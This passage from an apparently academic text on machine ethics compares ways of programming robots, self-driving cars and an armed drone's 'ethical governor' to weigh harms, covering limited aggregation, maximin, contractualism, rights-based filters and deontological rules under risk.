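Limited aggregation causes trouble for a programmer because it can leave a robot with no best option. Suppose a robot must choose between saving one person from death, 1,000 people from losing a hand, and a million people from a sprained wrist. Suppose also that the 1,000 lost hands outweigh the death and the million sprains outweigh the lost hands, but no number of sprains outweighs the death. Each verdict is attractive by itself, and limited aggregation allows all three, because losing a hand is close enough in severity to death, and a sprain to losing a hand, but a sprain is too far from death.

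Together they form a cycle, so no single score can represent them. The hands would have to score higher than the death, the sprains higher than the hands, and the death higher than the sprains.

Adjusting the weights does not help. If a death counts as 1,000 and a lost hand as 2, the 1,000 lost hands total 2,000, so each sprain must count for more than 0.002 for the million sprains to outweigh them. At 0.003 each, the million sprains total 3,000, but then 333,334 sprains are enough to outweigh the death. If a sprain counts as zero, sprains can never outweigh the death, but the million sprains no longer outweigh the hands. The programmer could cap the total for sprains, but the cap would have to be above the total for the hands and below the score for the death, which is impossible because the hands score higher than the death.

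A robot that compared the options in pairs and kept each winner would choose whichever option it considered last. If it compares the death with the hands, and then the winner with the sprains, it prevents the sprains. If it considers the death last, it saves the dying person, and if it considers the hands last, it saves the hands.

The cycle also shows that limited aggregation gives up the second premise of Harsanyi's argument, which requires a transitive overall ranking. A defender can reply that the verdicts of limited aggregation concern what the robot ought to do, not which outcome is better, but the robot still needs a way to choose.

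### Rankings that depend on the options

Voorhoeve's answer is to decide which harms are relevant once, for the whole set of options. When the robot must choose between preventing the death, the loss of the hands and the sprains, the possible death makes the sprains irrelevant. That leaves the death and the hands, so the robot saves the hands. If nobody is dying, the sprains become relevant and the robot prevents them instead. The dying person's presence therefore changes which of the others the robot helps, even though it does not save her.

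Planning software often discards unpromising options early to save time. When a robot maximises a total, discarding a losing option never changes the winner, but under Voorhoeve's rule it can. He denies that this is inconsistent, because the other options would have treated the dying person differently. Letting her die to save other people's hands can be compatible with respect for her, but letting her die to prevent sprains is not.

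Mann finds this unconvincing in another case. One option saves a person's life, a second saves 1,000 people from serious injury, and a third saves 999 people from serious injury and a million from headaches. She stipulates that 100 serious injuries outweigh a death and that 1,000 headaches outweigh one serious injury, so the third option beats each of the others in a direct comparison. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the robot still chooses the second, because the headaches are treated as irrelevant out of respect for the person whose life is at stake. The robot does not save that person, and it leaves a million people with headaches to prevent one more serious injury.

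It is also hard to decide how to measure a claim when a person can end up in more than two conditions. One of Mann's examples uses a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (full health). The first option leaves one person at 100 and a million others at 99, with headaches. The second cures the headaches, bringing the million to 100, but lets the one person die. Everyone dies under the third. If we measure each claim from the worst the person could face, the first option satisfies claims totalling 100 + 99 × 1,000,000 = 99,000,100, and the second satisfies claims totalling 100 × 1,000,000 = 100,000,000. All the claims are strong enough to be relevant, so the rule favours the second option, in which one person is left to die so that the others' headaches can be cured.

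The third option causes this result, though nobody would choose it. Robots often have such an option, since doing nothing in an emergency can be a disaster for everybody. A programmer could first remove any option that is worse for some people and better for nobody, but Mann shows that this would not remove the disastrous option if it spared even one survivor a headache.

Measuring each claim from the next-worst condition creates a different problem. If a robot can bring a dying person to any of a hundred levels of health, her claim to full health splits into a hundred claims of one unit each. If relieving a headache is also worth one unit, relieving a million headaches outweighs saving her life.

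Mann proposes to judge relevance pair by pair instead. A headache then counts against a serious injury but not against a death, even when all three are at stake in the same choice. Her rule also uses more information than which option wins each pair, so it can still choose when the winners form a cycle. A robot using the rule could not simply score each option. With 1,000 candidate trajectories, it would have to compare up to 499,500 pairs.

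The philosopher Joe Horton raised a further problem for limited aggregation in 2018, which two robots can illustrate. The first can save either Ana from death or a million people from a sprain, and it saves Ana. The second can save either another million people from a sprain or 1,000 people from losing a hand, and it prevents the sprains. Now suppose that a single controller directs both robots and must either keep both choices or reverse both. If Ana's possible death makes every sprain irrelevant, the controller compares her life with the 1,000 hands and reverses both choices. Horton argues that versions of limited aggregation that avoid this have another fault, because they can let a losing group win after both groups gain claims, even when the losing group gains fewer and weaker ones. Hart replies that the dilemma is not fatal to limited aggregation.

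A delivery robot's manufacturer, unlike any single robot, might have to weigh one death against a very large number of minor injuries. For example, it might have to choose between a gentle braking setting and a harsh one that prevents one death a year across the fleet but causes thousands of sprained wrists. Limited aggregation seems to favour the harsh setting however many sprains it causes. But when the manufacturer chooses, nobody is yet dying, and each person on the street faces a small risk of each harm.

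## Risk spread in advance across many people

A manufacturer choosing a braking setting is in a different position from the bystander in the trolley problem, who decides on the spot whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. *Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs, 2022) lists the differences between this thought experiment and programming a car. The car's programmers decide long in advance and under uncertainty, and the same decision then comes up repeatedly.

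Spreading risk in advance might answer the objection to harm minimisation that Ana's gain does nothing for Ben. If every robot in the city follows the rule, Ben will sometimes be in Ana's place, and a rule that lowers total harm may also lower his own risk. If it does, the designers can defend the rule to him by pointing to his lower risk, without appealing to the total.

### The argument from self-interest

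Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller developed this idea in 2017 into a contractarian argument about cars, which derives rules from what self-interested people would agree to. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, set out the argument in two steps before criticising it.

In the first step, every owner chooses how her own car behaves in a crash. It can either protect its occupants above all else or minimise harm to everyone. With made-up numbers, an owner's yearly risk of death per 100,000 might be:

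| | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises harm | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Her car protects its occupants | 0.7 | 1.5 |

An owner is safer if her car protects its occupants, whatever other owners do. But if all owners choose this setting, each faces a risk of 1.5, instead of the 1.0 they would face if all cars minimised harm. Even owners who would gladly minimise harm if others did so will switch, because they do not want to be exploited. Everyone therefore has a selfish reason to want the law to impose one setting on all cars.

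The second step is to choose the setting. Gogoll and Müller argue that people don't know what position they will occupy in a future accident, so each person should treat every position as equally likely. The rule that harms the fewest people then also gives each person the best chance of escaping harm.

Harsanyi's imaginary chooser reasons the same way. But Hübner and White point out that Harsanyi imposes ignorance as a moral condition, to make the choice fair, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about real people. Their argument therefore doesn't need Harsanyi's moral premise, but it fails for anyone who knows more about her likely position than they assume.

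### A rule that is worse for every cyclist

Suppose a city of a million people has to choose between two rules for its self-driving cars:

| | Yearly risk under rule A | Expected deaths | Yearly risk under rule B | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950,000 people who do not cycle | 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 0.8 in 100,000 | 7.6 |
| 50,000 cyclists | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 2 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Everyone | | 10 | | 8.6 |

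Rule B minimises harm. A self-interested person who did not know whether she cycles would also choose it, since her risk under B is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.86 in 100,000. But cyclists do know that they cycle, and B doubles the risk to each of them. The designers can tell a cyclist that she would have chosen B if she had not known who she was, but this is Harsanyi's moral argument and no longer appeals to her actual self-interest.

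Rule B is in the interest of anyone whose chance of being a cyclist is below one in six. In a second hypothetical city, everyone cycles for three years of a sixty-year life. At any time 5% of its people are cyclists, so B again causes 8.6 deaths a year. But here B lowers everyone's lifetime risk, from 60 in 100,000 to 51.6 (57 × 0.8 + 3 × 2). Harm minimisation selects B in both cities because the yearly totals are the same, but cyclists have a selfish reason to accept B only in the second city.

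The case for rule B also depends on what we compare it with. If human drivers currently expose everyone to a risk of 3 in 100,000, the designers can truthfully tell a cyclist that B cuts her risk by a third, but she can answer that A would cut it by two thirds. The comparison with human drivers is a good argument for having self-driving cars, but it does not justify choosing B over A.

### Leben's maximin

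Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposes an alternative to the utilitarian rule. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action, then takes the action that a self-interested person would agree to in Rawls's "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides who she is. Like Rawls, Leben thinks she would choose maximin. In the first city, maximin selects rule A, because the highest risk is 1 in 100,000 under A and 2 in 100,000 under B.

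Harsanyi's chooser does not know who she is either, yet she maximises the average. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) explains the disagreement by how much the veil hides. Suppose one option gives each of six people 10 units of something everyone needs, and another gives one person 120 and the rest nothing. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six expects 20 units from the second option, so she should take it. Leben, following Rawls, also hides how many people are in each position, so the chooser knows that somebody gets nothing but cannot work out her chance of being in that position. Leben thinks she should therefore take the first option, which guarantees her 10 units.

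In a collision, maximin can lead to many more expected deaths than harm minimisation. Suppose a car can go straight on, leaving a pedestrian with a 40% chance of survival, or swerve, leaving its only passenger with a 50% chance. Nobody else is in danger. Under either rule, the car swerves. If the car is carrying three passengers with a 50% chance each, swerving causes 1.5 expected deaths and going straight on causes 0.6, so a harm-minimising car goes straight on. Under maximin the car still swerves, and a bus with thirty passengers would swerve too, causing 15 expected deaths.

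Leben lets the number of people harmed count only when the worst outcomes are tied. If a car must kill either one person or five, the worst outcome is a death either way. His earlier method set aside all the tied deaths at once, which left nothing to compare, so the car chose at random. In the book he replaces this with "leximin", which sets aside one tied death on each side and compares what remains, so the car kills one person instead of five.

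He made the change because the earlier method could rank giving three people 1, 2 and 2 units and giving them 1, 1 and 2 as equally good, although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. He proves that leximin never makes this mistake, but adding up the units never makes it either, so the proof is no reason to prefer leximin to adding.

Leximin also makes the car very sensitive to small changes in its estimates. Suppose one action leaves one person with a 99% chance of death and another leaves five people with the same chance. The car saves the five. If the five instead face a 98% chance of death, the car saves the one, and the expected number of deaths rises from about one to about five. Probably no planner can estimate survival to within one percentage point.

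### Keeling's objections

Keeling (2017) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. One of his doubts is whether a probability of survival is a "primary good", as survival itself is. Rawls had people in the original position distribute primary goods, which are useful to everyone whatever their aims. If a probability of survival isn't one, they are choosing between gambles on survival, and Rawls's argument does not carry over directly.

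Keeling also appeals to a condition closely related to continuity in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then a gamble that almost certainly gives A, with a small enough chance of C, should still be better than B. Maximin violates this condition. Suppose one policy gives each of a million people a 90% chance of survival, while another saves 999,999 for certain and gives the last person an 89% chance. Someone equally likely to be any of the million has a 10% chance of dying under the first policy and about a one in nine million chance under the second. Maximin selects the first, with 100,000 expected deaths, because the worst-off person has a 90% chance of survival rather than 89%.

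Leben could reply that people behind his veil don't know these numbers. But hiding a person's identity is enough to stop her favouring herself, so he needs a separate reason to hide the numbers. His reason is that the veil is meant to produce cooperation, and people who know that only 2% of them are paralysed might gamble on not being among that 2%.

The cyclists have reason to fear this. But designers who ignore how many people are harmed will accept almost any loss to the majority. Suppose a third rule gives cyclists a risk of 1.01 in 100,000 and everyone else a risk of 0.1 in 100,000. It would cause about 1.5 deaths a year, compared with ten under rule A. Maximin still selects rule A, because it spares each cyclist an extra risk of one in ten million.

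A further problem is that Leben's method considers people's gains and losses from their present state, not only the results, so when it is used to choose a rule, it favours whichever one is already in force. If rule A is in force, switching to B raises each cyclist's risk by 1 in 100,000, so the city should keep A. If B is in force, switching to A raises everyone else's risk by 0.2 in 100,000, while keeping B raises nobody's, so the city should keep B. Leben designed the method for single actions, in which the starting point is usually clear.

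### What to say to the person who dies

Contractualists such as Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, but they disagree about how to measure a person's objection to a risk. Ex ante contractualists measure it by the risk she faces beforehand. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon took the ex post view, on which the objection depends on the harm that actually results.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless the state vaccinates them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other leaves survivors unharmed but gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. Each child's prospects are better with the second vaccine, and Frick thinks the state may use it. An ex post contractualist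 has to prefer the first, because a child who dies has a stronger objection than a child left with a paralysed leg.

Frick supports his answer by imagining that only one child is at risk. Her doctor could give her the second vaccine for her own sake. It is hard to see why giving it to her should become wrong because other children receive it too.

Critics reply that with a million children the deaths are practically certain. The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person's objection should be based on the full harm, even if we cannot say who the person will be. The same point applies to cars. If deaths under rule B are independent, the chance that nobody dies in a given year is about 1 in 5,400, so the designers cannot say that they merely took a chance that someone would be killed.

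But the ex post view also has an awkward consequence. Delivery vans kill somebody every year, and no one's parcel matters as much as a life. If we may not add up the benefits to different customers, the victim's objection seems to rule out deliveries altogether. Scanlon answered that drivers need only take reasonable care, but this standard requires a way to decide how much care is reasonable.

In the city with 50,000 permanent cyclists, the ex ante view conflicts with harm minimisation. Each cyclist can object to an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 under rule B, while anyone else can object to an extra risk of only 0.2 in 100,000 under rule A. If we compare objections one at a time, the cyclist's is the strongest, so the city must choose A although it causes 1.4 more deaths a year. On the ex post view, every death grounds an equally strong objection, and the city should choose B if the number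 of objections breaks the tie. An ex ante contractualist who accepts limited aggregation could also choose B, if a risk of 0.2 in 100,000 is close enough to 1 in 100,000 for the smaller objections to count against the larger ones.

Suppose a car following rule B kills Ben while he is cycling. In the city where everyone cycles for three years, the designers can justify the rule to his family by saying that it gave him a better chance of a long life than rule A would have. In the other city, they could say only that other people gained.

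Nobody asked Ben, so even the better answer appeals to his interests rather than his consent. Leben gives real consent priority over a robot's default values, so a robot shop assistant may sell cigarettes to an informed adult. He accepts that a car has no time to ask before a collision, and compares this with emergency medicine. A city does have time to ask before it adopts a rule. But unlike a smoker, who accepts a risk to himself, a majority that votes for rule B accepts one on behalf of the cyclists.

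### When a lower risk for everyone is not enough

The philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery" in 1975. Whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill her and give her organs to the patients. Suppose 20 people in a city of a million die each year for lack of an organ, and the lottery kills 10 people to save them. Everyone's yearly risk of dying from either cause falls from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, but most people still find the lottery appalling.

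Hübner and White argue that Gogoll and Müller's reasoning parallels the case for the lottery. It also gives no principled way to exclude bystanders on the pavement from the calculation, since anyone might turn out to be one.

Frick distinguishes the lottery from the vaccine with a test for policies that have several stages. We must be able to justify each stage to everyone affected, using what we know by then. The lottery fails because it requires a surgeon to kill someone whose name he knows, whereas after the vaccine is injected, nobody has to do anything more to the children who will die.

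A car that swerves into one pedestrian to spare two others looks more like the surgeon, because its sensors have already detected the particular person it will hit. The designers might reply that they decided years earlier and that nobody decides anything at the moment of the crash. But the same could be true of a robot surgeon running the lottery, and automating the lottery would not make it acceptable.

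### Shifting risk without a dilemma

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan point out in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) that most of a car's influence on who gets hurt comes from ordinary driving. A car passing between a truck and a cyclist, for example, has to choose a position in its lane. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passengers safer and the cyclist less safe, although almost every such pass ends without a collision.

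Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a fleet makes 100 million of these passes a year. If the cars keep to the middle of the lane, they kill one cyclist and three passengers. If they keep 20 centimetres closer to the cyclist, they kill two cyclists and one passenger. The total falls from four deaths to three, but the risk to cyclists doubles. An investigator who examined any one of the crashes would probably find nothing wrong. The shift in risk would show up only in a comparison of who died across the whole fleet.

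Leben similarly notes that small differences in how a car angles itself as it slows down can add up over millions of interactions. He predicts that a utilitarian rule would cause fewer collisions in total and that his own rule might cause fewer fatal ones, but he does not test either prediction.

Lane position passes Frick's test more easily than a deliberate swerve, because the car does not direct a likely death at a particular person at any stage. The remaining question is whether the cyclists also benefit.

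### Shared risks and fixed groups

The ex ante defence works best if people often move between the groups, as in the city where everyone cycles for a few years. It also works well for rules that make every group safer. Suppose the first city can adopt a rule that leaves cyclists' risk at 1 in 100,000 and lowers everyone else's to 0.9 in 100,000. This rule would cause 9.05 deaths a year, compared with 8.6 under rule B. Harm minimisation still favours B, but the designers could defend the new rule to every resident.

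The defence fails for people who bear a risk and gain nothing. If delivery robots add an annual risk of death of 0.1 in 100,000 for 50,000 residents who never order parcels, one of them will die about every twenty years. Cheaper parcels for people elsewhere do not make the risk worth taking for the residents, however many customers there are.

Designers can also make a rule look fairer than it is by not finding out whom it endangers. If nobody records whether the victims were cyclists, rule B seems to give everyone the same risk of 0.86 in 100,000. A company that relies on the ex ante defence therefore needs to estimate the risk to each group before release and check those estimates against the deaths that occur afterwards.

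A rule against any increase in anyone's risk would be too strict, because it would block many useful safety measures. Early airbags saved many lives in the United States, but they also killed some small children in front seats. Regulators kept the airbags, allowed some owners to install off switches, and required safer designs.

The city could also compensate the cyclists. At the American value of $14.2 million for a statistical life, rule B costs each cyclist the equivalent of $142 a year and benefits each other person by $28.40. A yearly charge of about $7.50 on each person who does not cycle would fully compensate the cyclists and leave both groups better off by this measure. The city could also spend the money on protected cycle lanes, which would reduce the risk itself. If it does neither, the cyclists bear the extra risk and receive nothing, even though the winners could afford to compensate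 them.

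## Placing rights and limits on the sum

A city can compensate cyclists for a small extra risk, but compensation does little for a pedestrian whom a car hits to save two other people. To protect her, designers can keep the sum but limit how far it determines the car's choice, using a filter, a strict order of priority, a very large penalty or a threshold.

### Filters, priorities, penalties and thresholds

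Suppose a car cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, two people on the road ahead each have a 50% chance of dying, or 1.0 expected deaths in total. If it swerves onto the pavement, one pedestrian has a 60% chance of dying, or 0.6 expected deaths, so a harm-minimising car swerves.

To build a filter, designers give the software a list of forbidden actions as well as the usual probabilities and values. The software deletes the forbidden actions and picks the remaining action with the best total. If driving onto an occupied pavement is on the list, the car stays in its lane, even if twenty people are ahead of it or a pedestrian on the pavement would suffer only a bruise, because the software never calculates a total for a deleted action.

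A filter can also rule out every available action. A car already sliding towards a crowded pavement may have no path that avoids the pavement, but it still has to take one. Geisslinger's planner drops its maximum acceptable risk when no trajectory can meet it, which happens in the most dangerous situations.

Under strict priority, which philosophers call lexical priority, designers rank the values. The software compares the options on the most important value and uses the next one only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The 2025 driving planner in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this kind of order among road users.

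Exact ties are rare when a computer estimates risks to many decimal places, so the lower-ranked values hardly ever affect the decision. Suppose Clara's care robot puts safety strictly above privacy, and she already has a pressure mat on her bathroom floor. If a camera would lower her daily risk of a serious injury by a further one in a billion, the robot films her every day, even though it would take about 2.7 million years of filming, on average, to prevent one injury.

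An engineer might tell the robot to treat small differences as ties. Suppose it ignores any difference in risk of up to one in a million and has three settings:

| Setting | Daily risk of serious injury | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Film all day | 1.0 in a million | Lowest |
| Film only at night | 1.6 in a million | Middle |
| Never film | 2.2 in a million | Highest |

The robot prefers filming at night to filming all day, because the two tie on safety and filming at night is more private. For the same reason, it prefers never filming to filming at night. But it prefers filming all day to never filming, because a difference of 1.2 in a million is too large to ignore. These preferences form a cycle, as the verdicts of limited aggregation did. The engineer can break the cycle by comparing every setting with the safest one available. The robot then films at night, but it stops filming altogether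 if somebody later removes the all-day setting.

A large penalty leaves the forbidden action in the sum but gives it such a high harm score that the planner seldom chooses it. Suppose a death counts as 1 and hitting someone on the pavement adds 1,000,000. The car in the first example then stays in its lane. But the planner multiplies the penalty by the probability of hitting someone, so it would also choose a certain death on the road over a two-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian on the pavement. No planner's estimates are that accurate, so errors in them could determine who dies.

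An infinite penalty is worse because it gives any action with even a tiny chance of breaking the rule an expected value of minus infinity, the same as an action that certainly breaks it, as Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Almost every path along a street carries some chance of hitting a pedestrian, so the car could not rank those paths.

With a threshold, the prohibition no longer applies once enough is at stake. For example, the car might stay off the pavement unless killing one pedestrian would save at least five people. The rule works like a filter below that threshold, and the car compares totals once the threshold is reached. It would therefore let four people die rather than kill one pedestrian, but would kill the pedestrian to save five. If a van hides one of the five people ahead, the miscount is enough to reverse the decision.

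### Keeping uninvolved people out of a crash

Hübner and White propose that a car should minimise harm among the people already involved in an impending crash, but may not draw in anyone else to lower the total. Under this rule, it should not drive into a pedestrian on the pavement or a customer in a roadside café to save its occupants or people in other cars. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a similar rule in 2017.

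Hübner and White offer two grounds for the restriction. One comes from Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A negative right is a right not to be harmed, and a positive right is a right to be helped. When the stakes are comparable, negative rights come first, however many people are on each side. The pedestrian has a negative right not to be killed, while the two people on the road have only a positive right to be rescued, so the car must stay in its lane.

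Foot might not have applied this to cars. In her version of the trolley problem, the trolley's driver must steer into either five men or one. She thought he would violate a negative duty either way and should therefore kill the one. A self-driving car seems to be in the driver's position, since it will hit the people ahead if it stays in its lane. Hübner and White reply that whoever designs the algorithm is more like a bystander who can divert the trolley. But the manufacturer, unlike a bystander, built the vehicle and put it on the road.

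The other ground, that the people in danger may have unequal claims, avoids this difficulty. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued for it in 1976. In one of her cases, a mayor can divert a trolley from five railway workers towards a picnicker. The workers knew about the danger and received extra pay for it, whereas the mayor had invited the picnicker and guaranteed that the spot was safe. Thomson thinks the picnicker has the stronger claim against the mayor, so the mayor should let the five die. Similarly, a pedestrian can reasonably expect to be safe on the pavement, has not chosen to mix with motor traffic, and may gain nothing from self-driving cars.

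The two grounds give "uninvolved" different meanings. If the restriction rests on rights, people are uninvolved if they would be unaffected were the car to take no action. If it rests on claims, they are uninvolved if they have not entered traffic and accepted its dangers. Hübner and White leave the choice open, but it can change whom the car hits. Applied to four cases, the two readings give:

| Person | By rights | By claims |
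|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the pavement beside the car | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Pedestrian on the pavement, in the path of a skidding car | Involved | Uninvolved |
| Cyclist in the next lane | Uninvolved | Probably involved |
| Cyclist directly ahead of the car | Involved | Probably involved |

Both readings forbid the swerve onto the pavement in the first example, even though this adds 0.4 expected deaths. They differ on the cyclist in the next lane. He is unharmed if the car stays in its lane, so he has a negative right not to have it swerve into him. But he also chose to ride in traffic, so on the claims reading the car may count him like anyone else and hit him to save two people.

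The cyclist's claim is unclear. He knows that roads are dangerous, but he may not benefit from self-driving cars, and his bicycle endangers hardly anyone. If he rides on the road only because the city has built no cycle lane, riding there is weak evidence that he accepts the danger.

The skidding car is a problem for the rights reading. The pedestrian in its path is involved, because the car will hit her if it does nothing. If the car could avoid her only by steering back into a driver on the road, the driver's right not to be hit would override her right to rescue. Few people would expect this from a rule meant to protect pedestrians.

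The rights reading also depends on what counts as taking no action, which is hard to define for a machine that replans ten times a second. Braking within the lane is a better definition than keeping the wheels straight, which would take the car off the road at the next bend. But a car that started changing lanes a second ago may already be heading for the cyclist, who is then involved only because of that earlier decision.

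The claims reading requires the car to know why someone is where she is, and the car can get this wrong. For example, if a cyclist swerves to avoid a person hidden from the car by a van, the car may misjudge why she swerved.

Hübner and White expect fixed limits to make cars easier to understand. Other drivers can more easily predict a car that never swerves into the next lane than one that optimises freely, and investigators can more easily work out why the restricted car acted as it did. The two also think the public would accept their restriction more readily than plain harm minimisation. They had no direct evidence for this in 2018, because the pictures in existing surveys showed everyone on the road or stepping onto it, so respondents had never judged a case with someone clearly uninvolved.

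### Prohibitions in an armed drone

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, combined a filter with a sum in a simulated drone. Their "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. They named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe bounds.

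The governor receives the proposed attack, sensor data, a set of prohibitions and a set of obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's orders. For instance, the drone may not attack a hospital or a cultural site. The obligations, such as attacking enemy convoys, come only from the orders. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or that no obligation requires.

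If the attack passes, the governor searches for a weapon and a release position. For each position it estimates the casualties and damage to buildings, which Arkin and colleagues call "carnage", and it selects the position with the least. The amount of collateral damage allowed depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The governor allows none at level 1 and even a large amount at level 5, provided the attack breaks no prohibition.

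In one simulation, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral. The cemetery counts as a cultural site, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a weapon release position that damages neither building but may kill the people in the taxi.

The governor includes someone in the taxi in its casualty estimate but assigns them no rights. Its search may also miss the least harmful attack, because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first weapon that has an acceptable position. It can therefore choose a bomb that may kill one civilian without checking whether a smaller missile would destroy the target and kill none. Designers could fix this by making the governor compare all the weapons before choosing one.

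Arkin hopes robots that follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would reduce civilian casualties. The simulation cannot test this, because it used hypothetical weapon data and assumed the drone could identify its targets. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said his group was also using a version of the governor in health care.

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote separate formal models of utilitarian and deontological judgement and applied them to the same decisions. In their main case, a drone is flying to destroy an enemy launcher that threatens an ammunition factory when the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone, or continue to the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the civilians be harmed.

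The utilitarian model uses no numbers. It divides the facts in each outcome into positive and negative ones. If decision 1 leads to outcome *s*₁ and decision 2 to *s*₂, then decision 1 is better only if

Positive(*s*₁) ≻ Positive(*s*₂) and Negative(*s*₁) ≻ Negative(*s*₂)

where ≻ means "is preferable to". If neither decision passes both tests, the verdict is "undetermined". That is the result for the drone until the designers say how people compare with goods. If they rank people first, the model accepts blocking the missile and rejects continuing.

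The deontological model does not use outcomes. Designers label each decision good, neutral or bad, and the model accepts any decision not labelled bad. Bonnemains and colleagues label both of the drone's decisions good, so the model accepts both and does not determine which one the drone should make. The two models conflict more sharply over pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people, which the utilitarian model accepts and the deontological model rejects.

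A third model uses the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means to a good end. Under this model, blocking the missile is impermissible because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether we should not expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk. Continuing is permissible if the harm to civilians has to be proportionate to only one benefit, since saving the factory meets that requirement, but not if the harm must be proportionate to every benefit, including the drone's survival.

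Ranking people above goods is another case of strict priority, under which a bruise would outweigh the loss of any factory. Bonnemains and colleagues call this ranking questionable because it applies whatever the size of the harm. They assume the drone knows exactly what each decision will lead to.

### When a robot might be breaking a rule

Without that knowledge, a robot needs a policy for actions that might break an absolute rule. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three. The robot could refuse any action with a chance of breaking the rule, but that would rule out almost everything. It could refuse only when it is certain the action would break the rule, but it is almost never certain. Or it could set a limit on the chance, such as 5%. Arkin's governor uses a limit of this kind by requiring the drone to identify a target with a level of confidence that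 people set before the mission.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for such limits. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and each group can be saved only by shooting the skier who threatens it. A moral rule permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and the skiers may not have noticed the danger.

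Suppose the limit is 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The limit permits shooting either one alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, so the limit forbids shooting both. Similarly, a drone with this limit could fire a separate missile at each of two trucks but could not drop one bomb on both, although the same people would die.

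Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that a constraint protects individuals, not groups. Each skier can object only to his own 4% chance of dying while innocent, and neither faces the combined 7.84% chance, so on this view the limit permits both shots.

Huemer shows that a limit on the risk to each person can forbid one act and permit a much worse one. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier in a just war can end it in three ways, each of which saves many times more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being non-combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. The limit forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant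 of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

A designer could instead limit the total risk from everything the robot does, but even a very cautious robot would soon exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of violating anyone's rights, and each act independently carries a 0.005% chance. The robot would exceed the limit after 1,026 acts, so a care robot that performs 200 a day would have to stop on the sixth day. If the limit covers each robot separately, the company can reset the total by replacing the robot. If it covers the whole fleet, one robot may have to leave Clara without help because of risks that other robots took.

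Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately. He argues that a shooter who could have shot either skier alone makes two choices when shooting both with a single bullet, so the shooter may do it. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, the shooter makes one choice with a 7.84% risk, which the limit forbids. A drone would then be allowed to drop the bomb on both trucks if it also carried two missiles, but not if it carried only the bomb. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive.

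He also tries to explain where the limit should come from. Suppose a robot may have promised Clara to stay out of her room this morning. Keeping a promise ranks above every other result, and breaking one ranks below. If there was no promise, going in to clean is worth 20 and staying out is worth 5. At a 50% chance of a promise, staying out is at least as likely as going in to reach any given level of value:

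| Result at least as good as | Staying out | Going in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

So the robot should stay out. If the chance of a promise is 49%, going in has a 51% chance of reaching 20 and staying out has only a 49% chance, so the argument no longer applies. The limit in this simple case is therefore 50%. Tarsney admits that this seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. He presents the 50% limit as a minimum, but a designer who wants a limit of 5% needs a different argument for it.

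A robot could also ignore tiny chances of breaking a rule, which would stop an absolute rule from forbidding almost everything. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) examines how such a policy depends on the way we divide up the possibilities. If a robot ignores chances below one in a million, it takes into account a 1.8-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian. But if its software lists hitting her with the left wheel and hitting her with the right wheel as separate events, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance, it ignores both.

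Huemer's solution is to give up infinite weights. If breaking a rule for certain has weight W, a 4% chance of breaking it has weight 0.04W, and two such chances have weight 0.08W, whether the drone uses one bomb or two missiles. W can be very large, so that breaking the rule is justified only in extreme cases. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can also use orthodox expected utility theory without abandoning their view.

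### Whether a threshold is a weight under another name

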